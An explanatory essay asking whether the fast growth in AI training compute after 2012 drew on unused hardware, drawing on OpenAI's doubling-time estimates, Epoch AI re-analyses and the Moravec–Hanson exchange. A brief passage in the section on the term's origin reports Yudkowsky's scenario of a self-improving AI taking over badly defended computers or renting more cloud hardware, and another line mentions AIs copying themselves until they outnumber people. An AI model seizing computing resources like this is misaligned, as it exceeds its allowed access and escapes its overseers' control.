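# Did the 2012–2018 surge in AI training compute use up a hardware overhang?

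## Training compute, graphics chips and the idea of a hardware overhang

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a machine-learning model. OpenAI estimated that the compute used in the largest training runs rose about 300,000-fold between AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012, and AlphaGo Zero, a Go-playing program from 2017. The largest runs kept growing after that, but more slowly. One explanation for both the surge and the slowdown is that the experiments of 2012 used only a tiny fraction of the computing power that already existed. On this account, graphics chips were cheap and plentiful but few researchers trained models on them, so runs could grow very fast until they caught up with the hardware. Writers on AI call this kind of gap between available and used computing power a hardware overhang.

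### Operations, chips and prices

A neural network is a long calculation containing adjustable numbers called parameters. To train one, a developer runs an example through the network, measures how far the output is from the right answer, works backward to find how each parameter contributed to the error, and adjusts all the parameters slightly to reduce it. These steps consist almost entirely of multiplication and addition, and the developer repeats them for every example, usually many times. Training compute is the total number of these operations, measured in FLOP (floating-point operations, which are sums and products of numbers with a fractional part).

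Training compute is a total number of operations (FLOP), whereas a chip's speed is measured in operations per second (FLOP/s). One petaflop/s is 10^15 operations per second, and a petaflop/s-day is the number of operations a machine performs at that speed in a day, which is 10^15 × 86,400, or about 8.64 × 10^19 FLOP. People in the field also use "compute" more loosely. LessWrong's *Compute*, a wiki entry on an online forum that hosts much of the discussion of AI risk, includes memory, networking and storage. These don't add to the operation count, but they help determine how many chips can work on one model at once.

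When the length of a run and the machines behind it are public, four numbers give a fair estimate:

training compute = number of chips × rated speed of each × fraction of that speed achieved × time

Training AlexNet took between five and six days on two GTX 580 graphics cards. OpenAI puts each card's rated speed at 1.58 × 10^12 FLOP per second and assumes that the training program achieved a third of it. That gives a total of about 5 × 10^17 FLOP, or 0.0058 petaflop/s-days, which a machine sustaining one petaflop/s would complete in a little over eight minutes.

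The GTX 580 is a graphics processing unit, or GPU. Manufacturers designed GPUs to draw images by doing the same small calculation for many pixels at once. Training a neural network also means repeating small calculations across large arrays of numbers, so a GPU suits the job far better than a general-purpose processor, which runs varied instructions more sequentially. But according to OpenAI, few people used GPUs for machine learning before 2012.

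Price-performance is the computing speed that a dollar of hardware buys. A hypothetical card that costs $500 and runs at 10^12 FLOP per second provides 2 × 10^9 FLOP per second per dollar. If the next model runs twice as fast at the same price, price-performance doubles, and the same budget pays for a training run twice as large. A laboratory can also make its run ten times larger by using ten times as many of the old cards. Price-performance doesn't change in that case, but the laboratory spends ten times as much on hardware unless it already owns the extra cards.

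### From doubling times to yearly growth

Analysts usually report the growth of training compute as a doubling time. A doubling time of T months means growth by a factor of 2^(12/T) a year. Conversely, growth by a factor of g a year means a doubling time of 12 / log₂(g) months, so tenfold growth a year corresponds to a doubling time of about 3.6 months.

| Doubling time | Growth in one year | Growth in five years |
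|---|---|---|
| 3.4 months | about 11.5-fold | about 205,000-fold |
| 5.7 months | about 4.3-fold | about 1,500-fold |
| 24 months | about 1.4-fold | about 5.7-fold |

The fastest of these rates is OpenAI's fit for the years from 2012. The slowest is roughly what OpenAI found for 1959 to 2012 and matches Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. The middle rate is close to the 4.2-fold annual growth fitted to the largest models after 2018 by Epoch AI, a research organisation that keeps a database of AI models.

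Over five years, compute that doubles every 3.4 months grows about 140 times as much as compute that doubles every 5.7 months. The 300,000-fold rise amounts to a little over 18 doublings, which take just over five years at 3.4 months each but would have taken 36 years at two years each.

### Where the term comes from

A hardware overhang, in the sense useful for the years after 2012, exists when developers could put far more computing capacity into training than they do. The phrase originally referred to hardware for running a finished AI and was used in a debate about how suddenly machines might overtake people.

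Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes on the dangers of advanced AI, was using the idea of a hardware overhang by late 2008 in *Hard Takeoff*, a blog post from his debate with the economist Robin Hanson, later published as a book by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (2013). He argued that hardware had run so far ahead of AI theory that people owned very fast computers they did not know how to use for thinking, and that getting the theory right would make all of that speed usable at once. The post also describes a cruder route to the same result, in which an AI that is improving itself slowly on a thousand processors might take over badly defended computers across the internet or rent a bigger cloud. It would then gain several orders of magnitude more hardware before becoming any cleverer.

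Two years later, Shulman and Sandberg (2010) treated the idea more carefully in *Implications of a software-limited singularity*. They examined an argument then common among forecasters that cheap processing power on the scale of the human brain was coming, and that human-level AI would follow within a couple of decades. Sandberg's *Why early singularities are softer* (2010), a summary of their talk, explains how an overhang affects this forecast. If hardware is the limiting factor, the first human-level AI will need about as much computing power as its makers can afford. Little will remain for running more copies, and later progress can go no faster than the hardware supply allows. If software is the limiting factor, hardware will have improved long past the necessary level by the time somebody finds the last missing insight. The overhang will then let people immediately run many copies,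 or faster and bigger ones. Sandberg concluded that a late breakthrough would bring a sharp transition.

*Future technology merger or trainwreck*, a blog post from spring 2011, quotes a short version of the idea, in which the gap widens every year the algorithm stays unsolved because Moore's law continues.

The wording then changed. LessWrong's *Computing Overhang*, which contributors revised heavily in October 2012, defines it as a situation in which new algorithms use existing computing power far more efficiently than earlier ones did. Its reference list includes Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon's 2012 book chapter, *Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import*. Muehlhauser and Bostrom (2014), in *Why We Need Friendly AI*, returned to the idea that cheap hardware could be available before the software, and described AIs copying themselves across it until they outnumbered people. *Superintelligence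 6*, a reading-group post on the fourth chapter of Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), lists among the reasons for a fast transition that a project might grow by orders of magnitude just by buying more machines. AI Impacts' *Hardware overhang* (2018), a reference page by a forecasting group, still defines the term by the hardware available to run powerful systems once the software exists.

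The training sense is more recent. *Taboo "compute overhang"*, a post online by April 2023, says researchers use the term in several incompatible ways and recommends avoiding it or defining it each time. If one definition is needed, the post suggests how far developers could quickly scale up the largest training runs. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* (2023) uses much the same definition and proposes measuring overhang in orders of magnitude of training compute.

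The same machines can have an overhang in one sense but not the other. A reader of *Cruxes for overhang* guessed that OpenAI had trained its language model GPT-4 on about 10,000 GPUs and could run it on about eight. If so, the training cluster could have run more than a thousand copies of the model. That would be a large overhang for running AI, even if training GPT-4 had taken every chip OpenAI could get and left no overhang for training.

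In the discussion under *Superintelligence 6*, readers of the chapter raised an objection that applies to both senses. One found it surprising that a project would reach human level on very little hardware if hardware was cheap and helpful, since its developers would have bought more long before. Another called such overhangs one-off events and thought it likely that developers had used them up already. Anyone who attributes the surge after 2012 to unused hardware therefore needs to explain why it had gone unused. One possible reason is that extra hardware is worth having only for a method that improves with it. Yudkowsky made this point in 2008 about Cyc, a project to write common-sense knowledge into a computer by hand, which he said he would not fear even on a computer the size of the Moon. If researchers before 2012 mostly used methods that gained little from larger runs, or did not know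 that their methods would gain, they had no reason to look for GPUs.

The question also has some bearing on policy. *Cruxes for overhang* examines whether training runs would grow in a burst after governments lifted a temporary cap on them, and its author doubts that good historical analogues exist. The surge after 2012 is at best a partial analogue, because no cap preceded it. But if the overhang explanation is right, the surge shows how fast training runs can grow when they start far below what the hardware allows.

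### What can accumulate

Unused computing time cannot be saved up, even over ten years. A GPU that sits idle all Monday cannot do two days' work on Tuesday. The ability to compute at a certain rate and price does last, in several forms.

Installed machines are the most obvious form of overhang, and they count even if they are busy with other work. OpenAI noted that most neural-network computing at the time of its analysis went into running models for users, and that companies could switch those machines to training. Low prices are a second form, which doesn't require anyone to own hardware in advance. If ten years of chip development have made operations a hundred times cheaper, a laboratory that skipped every intermediate generation can still buy the latest chip at the latest price. Programming tools are the third form. Once somebody has written software that lets scientists use a GPU without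 knowing graphics programming, other scientists can build on it.

So the length of the neglect matters only because other people made progress in the meantime. It also follows that developers can use up an overhang only once. In a catch-up phase, their training runs are smaller than the hardware allows, so the runs can grow faster than the hardware improves. Once they catch up, runs can grow only as fast as their limiting factor does.

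### Three ceilings and the overhang ratio

Several different things can limit a training run, and "capacity" could refer to any of them. It helps to define each limit over a fixed period, such as a month, because a single graphics card could in theory complete any run given enough time.

The *physical ceiling* is the largest training run that existing machines could carry out in that time. It is roughly the number of suitable chips multiplied by their speed, which is very large for a whole country or the world.

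The *technical ceiling* is the largest training run that the methods of the time could usefully spread over many chips. Chips that share a job must exchange results, and beyond some number they mostly sit idle until results arrive or do operations that barely improve the model. OpenAI gives such limits on parallel work, in both hardware and algorithms, as the reason the compute used to train a single model differs so much from the total in existence.

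The *spending ceiling* is the largest training run that any organisation is willing to pay for. OpenAI suspected that technical limits and willingness to spend together explain the change of pace around 2012, but found it hard to draw a strong conclusion from its data alone.

Dividing a ceiling by the size of the largest actual run gives the overhang ratio:

overhang ratio = ceiling / actual run

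A ratio of 1 means that there is no overhang under that ceiling. A ratio of 1,000 is an overhang of three orders of magnitude, the unit that AI Impacts proposed. Each ceiling has its own ratio, and the ratios can differ widely. Suppose, with invented numbers, that when two GTX 580 cards were training AlexNet, a research centre owned 2,000 of them. The software of the day could make good use of 20 cards on one network, and the centre's director would release eight. For a run of the same length, the physical ratio is then 1,000, the technical ratio 10 and the spending ratio 4. The researchers could have made their run four times larger immediately. A thousandfold increase might have been possible, but only with better software and the director's approval. The discussion under *Taboo “compute overhang”* similarly argues that forecasts should depend on how much hardware a laboratory uses and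 how much it could use if it wanted, not on the world's supply.

Runs can grow towards a ceiling that hardly moves, or they can grow because the ceiling rises. The same event can involve both. If a programmer finds a way to link 200 cards, the technical ceiling rises, and the larger runs that follow use up part of the overhang beneath the physical ceiling. Whether the surge used up an overhang therefore depends on which ceiling is meant. The natural reading for 2012 is the physical one, under which the chips already existed and researchers learned to combine them. If the main change was that companies became willing to pay much more, "hardware overhang" is a less fitting name, because the money could equally have bought chips that did not exist in 2012.

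### The argument in four premises

Spelled out, the explanation consists of four claims.

1. Training compute grew unusually fast after 2012.
2. Much usable capacity already existed in 2012.
3. The growth came mainly from drawing on that capacity, and not from better chips.
4. Growth slowed because developers had used the capacity up.

The claim that training compute grew "unusually fast" rests on a comparison with the two-year doubling before 2012. It would be weaker if better data showed equally fast growth in earlier decades, or if the surge depended on a few extreme cases, which would be poor evidence about the field as a whole. The obvious candidates are two Go programs, AlphaGo Zero and the related AlphaGo Master, which Epoch AI leaves out of its preferred fit because most of their compute went into simulating games.

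The claim about 2012 depends heavily on the word "usable". A count of the GPUs in the world's computers would establish only the physical ceiling. The claim would be weaker if the cards had too little memory for larger networks, if the connections between them were too slow for them to work together, if the networks of the time gained nothing from longer training, or if the leading laboratories of 2012 were already training on most of the machines they could get.

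OpenAI attributes part of the growth to hardware that performs more operations for the same price, but most of it to researchers who kept finding ways to use more chips in parallel and were willing to pay for them. Training compute is the product of the number of chips, their speed, efficiency and training time, so one can check how much each factor contributed to its growth. If faster and cheaper chips account for most of the 300,000-fold increase, the claim that the surge used up an overhang fails. A large contribution from the number of chips would not prove the claim, however, because those chips might have been in data centres in 2012 or made in 2016 for a customer with a new budget, and only the former count as capacity that already existed. Similarly, price falls before 2012 are part of the overhang, while later ones are new progress.

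The claim about the slowdown is the most open to challenge of the four. Epoch AI offers a "compute overhang" as one plausible explanation for the change of pace around 2018, but says it is not confident in that explanation. It could be wrong if the slowdown began while developers still had plenty of usable and affordable capacity, or if something else explains the slowdown better, such as a shortage of chips or a loss of interest in larger models. Doubt about the date would also weaken the claim. If the estimated start of the slowdown shifts by years depending on which models are included, it is hard to match to when the capacity ran out.

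These claims can fail separately, with different consequences. Laboratories may have left a great deal of spare capacity untouched in 2012 because they bought new machines instead, in which case the overhang was real but would not explain the surge. Existing hardware may also have supplied the compute for the surge while something unrelated ended it. The years from 2012 to 2018 would then show that a catch-up phase can happen, but not how long one lasts.

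## How the 3.4-month doubling was measured and how far it can be trusted

The 3.4-month doubling time comes from OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018), a blog post by Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez. They estimated how many operations went into training each of 15 machine-learning systems from 2012 to 2017, then fitted a line through the results. This small dataset was the first basis for the premise that training compute grew unusually fast after 2012. The strength of that premise depends on how they chose the systems and counted the operations, and on how much the doubling time changes under different choices.

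### Which systems went into the series

Amodei and Hernandez included results that were relatively well known, "used a lot of compute for their time", and came with enough published detail to estimate that compute. The series therefore tracks large runs, not typical research. They listed separately some important results that used little compute. One was the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, which was introduced in 2017. Training it took 0.089 petaflop/s-days, slightly less than the image-recognition network VGG had needed about three years earlier.

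A series of large runs suits the overhang question because only the largest runs can come near a ceiling. But the rule for choosing them has no numerical threshold, and at least one system on the chart seems too small to meet it. DQN, a program from December 2013 that learned to play Atari games, used 0.000027 petaflop/s-days, about 200 times less than AlexNet used the year before. A very low point early in a series makes the fitted line steeper.

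The estimates also depend on what counts as one operation and one training run. OpenAI counted additions and multiplications separately, and gave operations on low-precision numbers the same weight as those on high-precision numbers, which need more hardware. Its estimate for Neural Architecture Search, a Google project in which a program looked for good network designs by trying them out, covers the training of all 12,800 candidate networks. Counting each candidate as a separate run would make that entry thousands of times smaller.

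### Counting operations and counting chips

OpenAI preferred to count operations directly from a network's design. For AlexNet the calculation is:

1.2 million images × 90 passes through the images × 0.75 billion multiply-adds per image × 2 × 3

The factor of 2 is there because a multiply-add is two operations. The factor of 3 covers the whole training step, since working backward through the network to assign the error takes about twice as much computation as running an image forward. These rounded numbers multiply to about 4.9 × 10^17 operations. OpenAI gives 4.7 × 10^17, or 0.0054 petaflop/s-days.

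When a paper left out the details needed to count operations, Amodei and Hernandez estimated compute from chip time, usually assuming that the chips ran at 33% of their rated speed. This method gives 0.0058 petaflop/s-days for AlexNet. They counted operations for most of the papers and used chip time for "a significant minority". They used both methods where they could, and in most cases they checked with the researchers who had built the system.

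| System | Operation count (petaflop/s-days) | Chip time (petaflop/s-days) |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet (images) | 0.0054 | 0.0058 |
| Seq2Seq (translation) | 0.085 | 0.093 |
| VGG (images) | 0.098 | 0.12 |
| Deep Speech 2 (speech recognition) | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| Neural Architecture Search | 22 | 31 |

The two methods never differ by more than a factor of about 1.4 here, which is good evidence for the assumed 33% utilization. However, the chip-time estimate for Deep Speech 2 uses 50%. At 33%, it would have been about 0.17, a little over half of the direct count. OpenAI aimed only to be right within a factor of two or three.

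Errors of that size do surprisingly little damage, because the total growth was so large. The doubling time between any two systems is

doubling time = months between them / log₂(later compute / earlier compute)

*Interpreting AI compute trends* (Carey, 2018) puts AlphaGo Zero at 1,860 petaflop/s-days, which is about 320,000 times AlexNet's 0.0058, or 18.3 doublings. From September 2012 to October 2017 is 61 months, so compute doubled every 3.3 months on average, close to the 3.4 months given by the line through all 15 systems. If both estimates were wrong by up to a factor of three, in opposite directions, the number of doublings could be anywhere from 15.1 to 21.5 and the doubling time from 2.8 to 4.0 months, so errors in the estimates for individual systems could not have produced the surge.

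The correction OpenAI later made to its headline figure also matters little. AI Impacts' *Trend in compute used in training for headline AI results* preserves the original wording, which gave a doubling time of 3.5 months. The chart's caption already gave 3.43 months for the fitted line, so the change to 3.4 looks like rounding. The comparison with Moore's law changed more. The first version used an 18-month doubling time for chip capability, which would have given 12-fold growth over the period. The current version uses two years, which gives 7-fold growth.

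### The decades before 2012

The estimate that training compute doubled every two years before 2012 comes from a November 2019 addendum, in which Girish Sastry and colleagues at OpenAI extended the series back to the perceptron, a very early neural network that they date to 1959. Booms and funding collapses barely show in the data, but the addendum leaves out expert systems, programs of hand-written rules that attracted much of the investment in those decades.

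These older estimates are rougher. Computers varied more in their design and papers often omitted the details, so Sastry and colleagues aimed only for the right order of magnitude. But the long period limits how much such errors affect the doubling time. Doubling every two years for 53 years gives about 26 doublings. If the first and last estimates were each wrong by a factor of ten, in opposite directions, the doubling time would still be between about 19 and 32 months.

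Sevilla, Heim and colleagues (2022) found a similar trend in a larger dataset. In *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*, they fitted 19 systems from before 2010 and estimated a doubling time of 21.3 months, with a 95% interval of 17 to 29. They saw no jump in the data at the transition between eras and preferred 2010 over 2012 as the start of the faster period. The choice makes almost no difference to the rate, since compute doubled every 5.6 months from 2010 to 2022 and every 5.7 months from 2012 to 2022.

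### What happens when the series ends earlier

The choice of the last system matters much more than errors in the estimates. The most questionable entry on OpenAI's chart is Google's neural translation system of September 2016. OpenAI started from 96 graphics chips running for nine days, or about 2.5 petaflop/s-days. But Google's production version used 100 to 1,000 times as much data and went through it once instead of ten times, so it would have needed 10 to 100 times as much compute. OpenAI multiplied its starting figure by the geometric mean of that range, √(10 × 100), or about 32, to get 79 petaflop/s-days.

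The table shows the average doubling time from AlexNet, at 0.0058 petaflop/s-days, to several possible last systems.

| Last system | Date | Petaflop/s-days | Months since AlexNet | Doubling time in months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Speech 2 | December 2015 | 0.25–0.30 | 39 | 6.9–7.2 |
| Google translation, with the factor of 32 | September 2016 | 79 | 48 | 3.5 |
| Google translation, without it | September 2016 | 2.5 | 48 | 5.5 |
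| Neural Architecture Search | November 2016 | 22–31 | 50 | 4.0–4.2 |
| AlphaGo Zero | October 2017 | 1,860 | 61 | 3.3 |

So a guess about one system can change the doubling time by two months. The change is smaller within the range that OpenAI considered, where a factor of 10 gives 4.0 months and a factor of 100 gives 3.1. Without the factor, the doubling time is still about four months, because Neural Architecture Search appeared two months after that system with at least 22 petaflop/s-days and becomes the largest known run at the end of 2016. This estimate depends on counting 12,800 small networks as one run. Rejecting both the guessed factor and the combined search leaves 5.0 petaflop/s-days for Xception, an image network from the same autumn, and a doubling time of about five months.

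The Deep Speech 2 row is harder to reconcile with a steady trend. Among the systems whose arithmetic OpenAI published, the largest run of the first 39 months used only about 50 times as much compute as AlexNet. Over the next 22 months, the compute used by the largest run grew by a factor of more than 6,000, an average of one doubling in less than two months. The 3.4-month doubling time is therefore an average over a period of fairly slow growth and a period of much faster growth.

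The leap would begin a little earlier if the series included AlphaGo Fan, the first version of DeepMind's Go program. Sevilla and colleagues date it to September 2015 and treat it as the start of a new class of much larger runs. But their separate fit to record-setting models, those that used more compute than any before them, also gives slow early growth, with a doubling every 7.2 months from 2009 to 2016. That fit uses seven models and its interval runs from 3.1 to 11.9 months, so it can't rule out the faster rate.

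### The same years with twice as many systems

Sevilla and colleagues collected 123 systems from 1952 to 2022. To qualify, a system had to learn from data, advance the state of the art in published experiments, and be notable, for instance by having more than 1,000 citations. They used their own judgement for recent systems, which had not had time to gather citations. They counted only the final training run, because papers often don't report earlier trial runs.

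They then fitted a straight line to the logarithm of training compute. A slope of *b* orders of magnitude a year corresponds to a doubling time of about 3.6 / *b* months. To estimate the uncertainty in each slope, they repeated the fit 1,000 times on random resamples of the systems, each time multiplying every compute estimate by a random number between a half and two. The 95% intervals below come from those repetitions. They account for chance in the choice of systems and errors in individual estimates, but not for an error common to the whole method. Because the team borrowed its estimation methods from OpenAI, such an error would affect both studies.

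The team also looked at the period from AlexNet to AlphaZero, the December 2017 successor to AlphaGo Zero and the last system on OpenAI's chart. They called models that used far more compute than others of their time "large-scale" and the rest "regular-scale". Each cell gives the doubling time in months, its interval and the number of models.

| Period | All models | Regular-scale | Large-scale |
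|---|---|---|---|
| September 2012 to December 2017 | 3.7 (2.8–6.2), 31 models | 4.5 (3.2–7.8), 24 models | 3.0 (2.1–3.5), 7 models, from September 2015 |
| December 2017 to February 2022 | 4.5 (3.3–7.1), 62 models | 4.2 (3.1–6.0), 47 models | 8.7 (5.4–14.6), 15 models |
| Both periods together | 5.7 (4.9–6.8), 93 models | 5.7 (5.0–6.8), 72 models | 10.7 (7.8–27.2), 19 models |

With twice as many systems, the estimated doubling time for the early years rises only from 3.4 to 3.7 months, so Amodei and Hernandez's small sample did not distort their result much. But the interval is wide, running from 2.8 months, which means 20-fold growth a year, to 6.2 months, which means less than fourfold. Over 61 months, the slower rate would produce about 900-fold growth, far less than 300,000-fold. Publication date explains only about half of the variation in log compute among the 31 models.

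In the column for all models, compute doubled every 5.7 months over the whole period, which is slower than in either half. This can happen because the lines for the two halves don't meet. The line for the early years reaches 10^21 FLOP in December 2017, whereas the line for the later years starts from 5 × 10^19, twenty times lower. The typical notable model's training compute did not fall twentyfold that month, so a few enormous runs near the end of the first period probably pulled its line upwards. If so, the slope of that line exaggerates how fast compute grew in the rest of the field.

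### One trend that slowed, or two trends

Sevilla and colleagues offered two interpretations of these numbers. In the first, training compute followed a single trend, doubling about every four months until the end of 2017 and about every five months afterwards. In the second, a separate group of large-scale models appeared in late 2015, using two to three orders of magnitude more compute than the rest. Compute for regular-scale models kept doubling at a similar rate, every 4.5 months up to 2017 and every 4.2 months after it. If the second interpretation is right, Amodei and Hernandez would have measured a mixture of the two groups, and the arrival of large-scale models towards the end of their series would have made overall growth look faster.

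The team favoured two trends partly because they thought a drastic change in funding explained the large models, which came from big companies. The single trend had also failed as a forecast. Lyzhov (2021), in *“AI and Compute” trend isn’t predictive of what is happening*, had added newer systems to OpenAI's chart and found less than one doubling in the largest runs between 2018 and 2021, after about ten in the previous three years.

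These data give only weak support for a single trend that slowed. The intervals for all models before and after 2017 overlap almost entirely, so a change from 3.7 to 4.5 months could easily be chance, and the gap between the two lines makes it hard to speak of one trend. The case for two trends also has a weakness, because Sevilla and colleagues first picked out the large-scale models by eye and then set the numerical threshold to match. They counted a model as large-scale if the logarithm of its compute was more than 0.76 standard deviations above the average for systems published around the same time. They got similar growth rates for 2016 to 2022 with two lower thresholds, which strengthens the case somewhat. But any such threshold will pick out a group of unusually large models, whether or not they form a separate kind of project, and the team said it was not confident in the distinction.

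The 3.0-month doubling time for the large models has the narrowest interval in the table, and its seven points lie almost exactly on a line. But the series begins and ends with DeepMind's Go programs, AlphaGo Fan and AlphaZero, so it may largely reflect how quickly one company enlarged one project.

A single trend that slowed would fit the overhang explanation, because growth should slow as a catch-up phase ends. If there were two trends instead, the training compute of ordinary notable models kept growing at the same pace through 2017, and we need to explain why a few companies decided, from late 2015, to train at a different scale.

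### Whether the Go programs belong in the trend

AlphaGo Zero's 1,860 petaflop/s-days were about 24 times the figure for Google's translation system, even with the guessed factor, and at least 60 times that for Neural Architecture Search. One can reasonably object that AlphaGo Zero and its close relative AlphaGo Master should not determine the growth rate for a whole field.

Epoch AI's *Training compute of frontier AI models* accepts that objection because most of the operations went into simulating games. Including the two programs makes growth look faster before their release and slower after it. It lowers Epoch's estimate of growth after the slowdown from 4.2-fold to 3.3-fold a year. The average from 2010 to May 2024 hardly changes, at 5.3-fold a year either way. The two programs therefore affect total growth less than they affect the shape of the curve, especially how sharply it seems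 to bend around 2018.

The record-setting models in the 2022 data show a similar pattern. For 2016 to 2022, Sevilla and colleagues report a doubling time of 8.5 months with AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero and 7.5 months without them. (Their text gives one year for the first case, which doesn't match their table.) Leaving the two out brings the later rate close to the 7.2 months of 2009 to 2016, and most of the apparent slowdown in record-setting runs disappears. Each fit uses only seven to nine models, so this is more a reason for caution about the data than evidence that growth didn't slow.

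AlphaGo Zero is best left out when fitting a growth rate, because a single project 24 times larger than the next is poor evidence of how fast the largest runs were generally growing. It is still the best available evidence of how much compute a laboratory could put into a single project in 2017. DeepMind did carry out the computation, whatever share of it went into playing games, so AlphaGo Zero gives a lower bound on what was possible that year.

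### The growth rates that survive

Growth in training compute accelerated under all of these choices. The slowest early estimate for large runs, from record-setting models, is a doubling time of 7.2 months, with an interval that extends to 11.9 months. For record-setting models before 2010, the interval starts at 14.4 months, so the two intervals don't overlap. Training compute therefore grew unusually fast after about 2010 or 2012, and the first premise of the overhang argument holds.

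The 3.4-month figure is much less certain. It comes from a series that ends with the Go programs and is probably too fast as a general rate for large runs. If the series ends in late 2016, the doubling time is between 3.5 and 5.5 months, depending on the assumptions about translation and architecture search, and the fast end of that range depends on the guessed factor of 32. The regular-scale models in the 2022 re-analysis give a doubling time of 4.5 months. Epoch AI, using a larger database, found that compute for frontier models grew 6.9-fold a year between 2010 and June 2020, doubling every 4.3 months, while compute for all notable models grew only 3.2-fold a year, doubling about every seven months. A doubling time of four to five months, or roughly five- to eightfold growth a year, is therefore the safest estimate for the largest runs.

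This also changes how much growth there is to explain. Training compute grew between 3,800-fold and 5,300-fold from AlexNet to Neural Architecture Search, the last system before the end of 2016. One company's work on a board game accounts for the remaining factor of 60 or more, which brings the total to 300,000.

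## How much computing capacity stood unused before 2012

Long before 2012, AI researchers were using computers less powerful than the largest available. Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, recalled that the few AI centres of the 1950s had the biggest machines of the day. By 1990, ordinary AI programs ran at about the same speed as in the 1950s, although computers in general had become vastly faster.

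### Thirty years at one MIPS

Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, estimated that general computer power grew 100,000-fold from 1960 to 1990, while the power available to a single AI program stayed near 1 MIPS (million instructions per second). The machines researchers used became much cheaper but hardly any faster.

| Period | Typical AI machine | Price | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
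| 1960s | PDP-1, PDP-6 | a few million dollars | a good fraction of 1 MIPS |
| Early 1980s | Vax | $100,000 | 1 MIPS |
| Mid-1980s | Sun-3 workstation | $10,000 | about 1 MIPS |
| 1990 | low-end personal computer | $1,000 | 1 MIPS |

Funding explains much of this. Military support for AI declined sharply around the end of the Vietnam War, and laboratories made do with ageing equipment through the 1970s. Funding improved somewhat in the early 1980s, but many more research groups now shared it. According to the caption to Moravec's chart of the period, *The big freeze* (1998), researchers used the gains in efficiency to get more machines instead of faster ones. By 1990 computers were so cheap that nobody had a reason to buy cheaper ones. From then on each new generation of chips made AI programs faster, and the computing power available to them doubled about every year, reaching 30 MIPS in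 1994 and 500 in 1998. A later version of the chart, *AI's Sudden Boil*, extends the line to 1,000 MIPS in 2000.

These figures give a rough overhang ratio. In the 1950s it was close to 1, because AI researchers had the largest machines. By 1990 it had reached about 1,000, with a supercomputer doing about a billion calculations a second, or 1,000 MIPS. In 1998 the best supercomputers ran at a few million MIPS, compared with 500 for an AI program, a ratio of several thousand. So the gap kept widening even after the freeze ended.

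Chess was the main exception. Beating a famous player was good advertising, so computer companies lent chess programmers their best machines. IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, performed like a 3-million-MIPS computer when it played chess, though its special chips were useless for anything else. Otherwise, Moravec didn't expect anyone to devote a supercomputer to AI. He thought an owner would have little reason to tie up a rare $20 million machine imitating one person when physicists needed it for calculations that no other machine could do.

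### Why researchers did not pool their machines

In *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper*, Robin Hanson (1998) doubted that this history showed what Moravec thought it did. He asked whose computer was supposed to set the pace of progress. If it was the typical researcher's, funders could speed up the field by dismissing most researchers and giving supercomputers to the rest. If it was the best computer available to anyone in AI, Moravec needed to show which computer that was between 1960 and 1990. Hanson thought some AI researchers had used Connection Machines, an unusual kind of parallel computer, before 1990.

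Moravec replied that some had, with poor results. The manufacturer's CM-2 was a grid of tiny processors with slow links between them, and a handful of AI laboratories had received versions with 4,096 processors. During a sabbatical at the company in 1992, he tried about half a dozen ways of running his robot-mapping program on one. The program repeatedly had to align two separate grids, which left the processors waiting for data, and he never got more than about 40 MIPS, the speed of two workstations like the one on his desk. He wrote that other users had the same experience and that the CM-2s in AI laboratories saw very little use. These machines had plenty of physical capacity, but the technical ceiling for his program was barely above what his workstation already provided.

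His main answer, however, was that all the money spent on AI computing over decades would not have bought and maintained one serious supercomputer. That is hard to reconcile with his own account of the 1960s, when several centres had machines costing a few million dollars each. It fits the late 1990s even less well. Later in the exchange he offered a simple model, which he described as "like today", in which 1,000 researchers each use $100,000 worth of computing a year. The total of $100 million would pay for several $20 million machines, but the money was divided among people who each needed a computer.

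Moravec also considered pooling equipment. Giving the equipment of 99% of AI sites to the remaining 1% would have increased each remaining program's power 100-fold. With power doubling every year, that is a lead of about seven years, but he guessed that the political fallout would have cut funding by 90%. Hanson replied that the surviving programs would still have been ahead by Moravec's own logic. Moravec therefore added a second constraint to his model, the number of people making discoveries. In the model, cheap computers reach human-level power in year 20, while ten researchers with supercomputers would have that power in year 14. But he doubted that ten people could make enough attempts in that time, since many advances depend on luck. Hanson replied that the model needed an estimate of how discoveries depend on both people and machines, which neither of them had.

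Hanson's other objection, which matters more for the overhang argument, is that many AI researchers had avoided the fields where Moravec saw progress follow hardware, such as vision and speech, because those fields looked limited by computing power. They chose problems where they thought programs lacked knowledge, which a faster computer would not have supplied. Moravec called their approach a mistake, but conceded that this belief had kept some of them from seeking bigger machines. A supercomputer in a weapons laboratory was therefore of no practical use to hand-written reasoning programs.

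Moravec's freeze also seems to conflict with OpenAI's finding that training compute doubled about every two years from 1959 to 2012, with hardly any trace of the AI winters. At that rate, compute would have grown about 33,000-fold during the 30 years in which Moravec saw almost no change. But Moravec recorded only the speed of machines, while training compute also grows when a run lasts longer. Extending a run from one minute to 23 days on the same computer would produce the same 33,000-fold increase. OpenAI also chose prominent results from learning systems, whose developers may have had better machines than most, so its series is closer to the maximum that Hanson asked about. Together, the two series suggest that the typical AI program fell far behind the hardware while the largest learning experiments kept up with the improvement in chips. MIPS is also a crude unit, as Anders Sandberg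 noted in the same set of commentaries, because it depends heavily on the benchmark and the type of processor.

### From gaming cards to research machines

The chips in AlexNet's computer came from a market unrelated to AI. According to *Deep Learning in Neural Networks* (2014), a survey of the field, competition for video-game customers drove down the price of graphics cards, and the fast matrix multiplication that games need can speed up neural-network training by a factor of 50 or more. *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021), a textbook, gives one reason for the advantage: 16 processor cores running at a quarter of the speed of one fast core use the same electrical power and together do four times as much work.

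Until 2007, scientists who wanted to use a graphics card had to write their calculations as drawing operations. Two groups did this for neural networks in 2005 and got modest speed-ups. In 2007 the chip maker Nvidia released CUDA, which let people program its cards in a language much like C. The cards were already common. *Large-scale Deep Unsupervised Learning using Graphics Processors* (Raina, Madhavan and Ng, 2009) noted that the typical card in a new desktop computer had more than a hundred processing cores.

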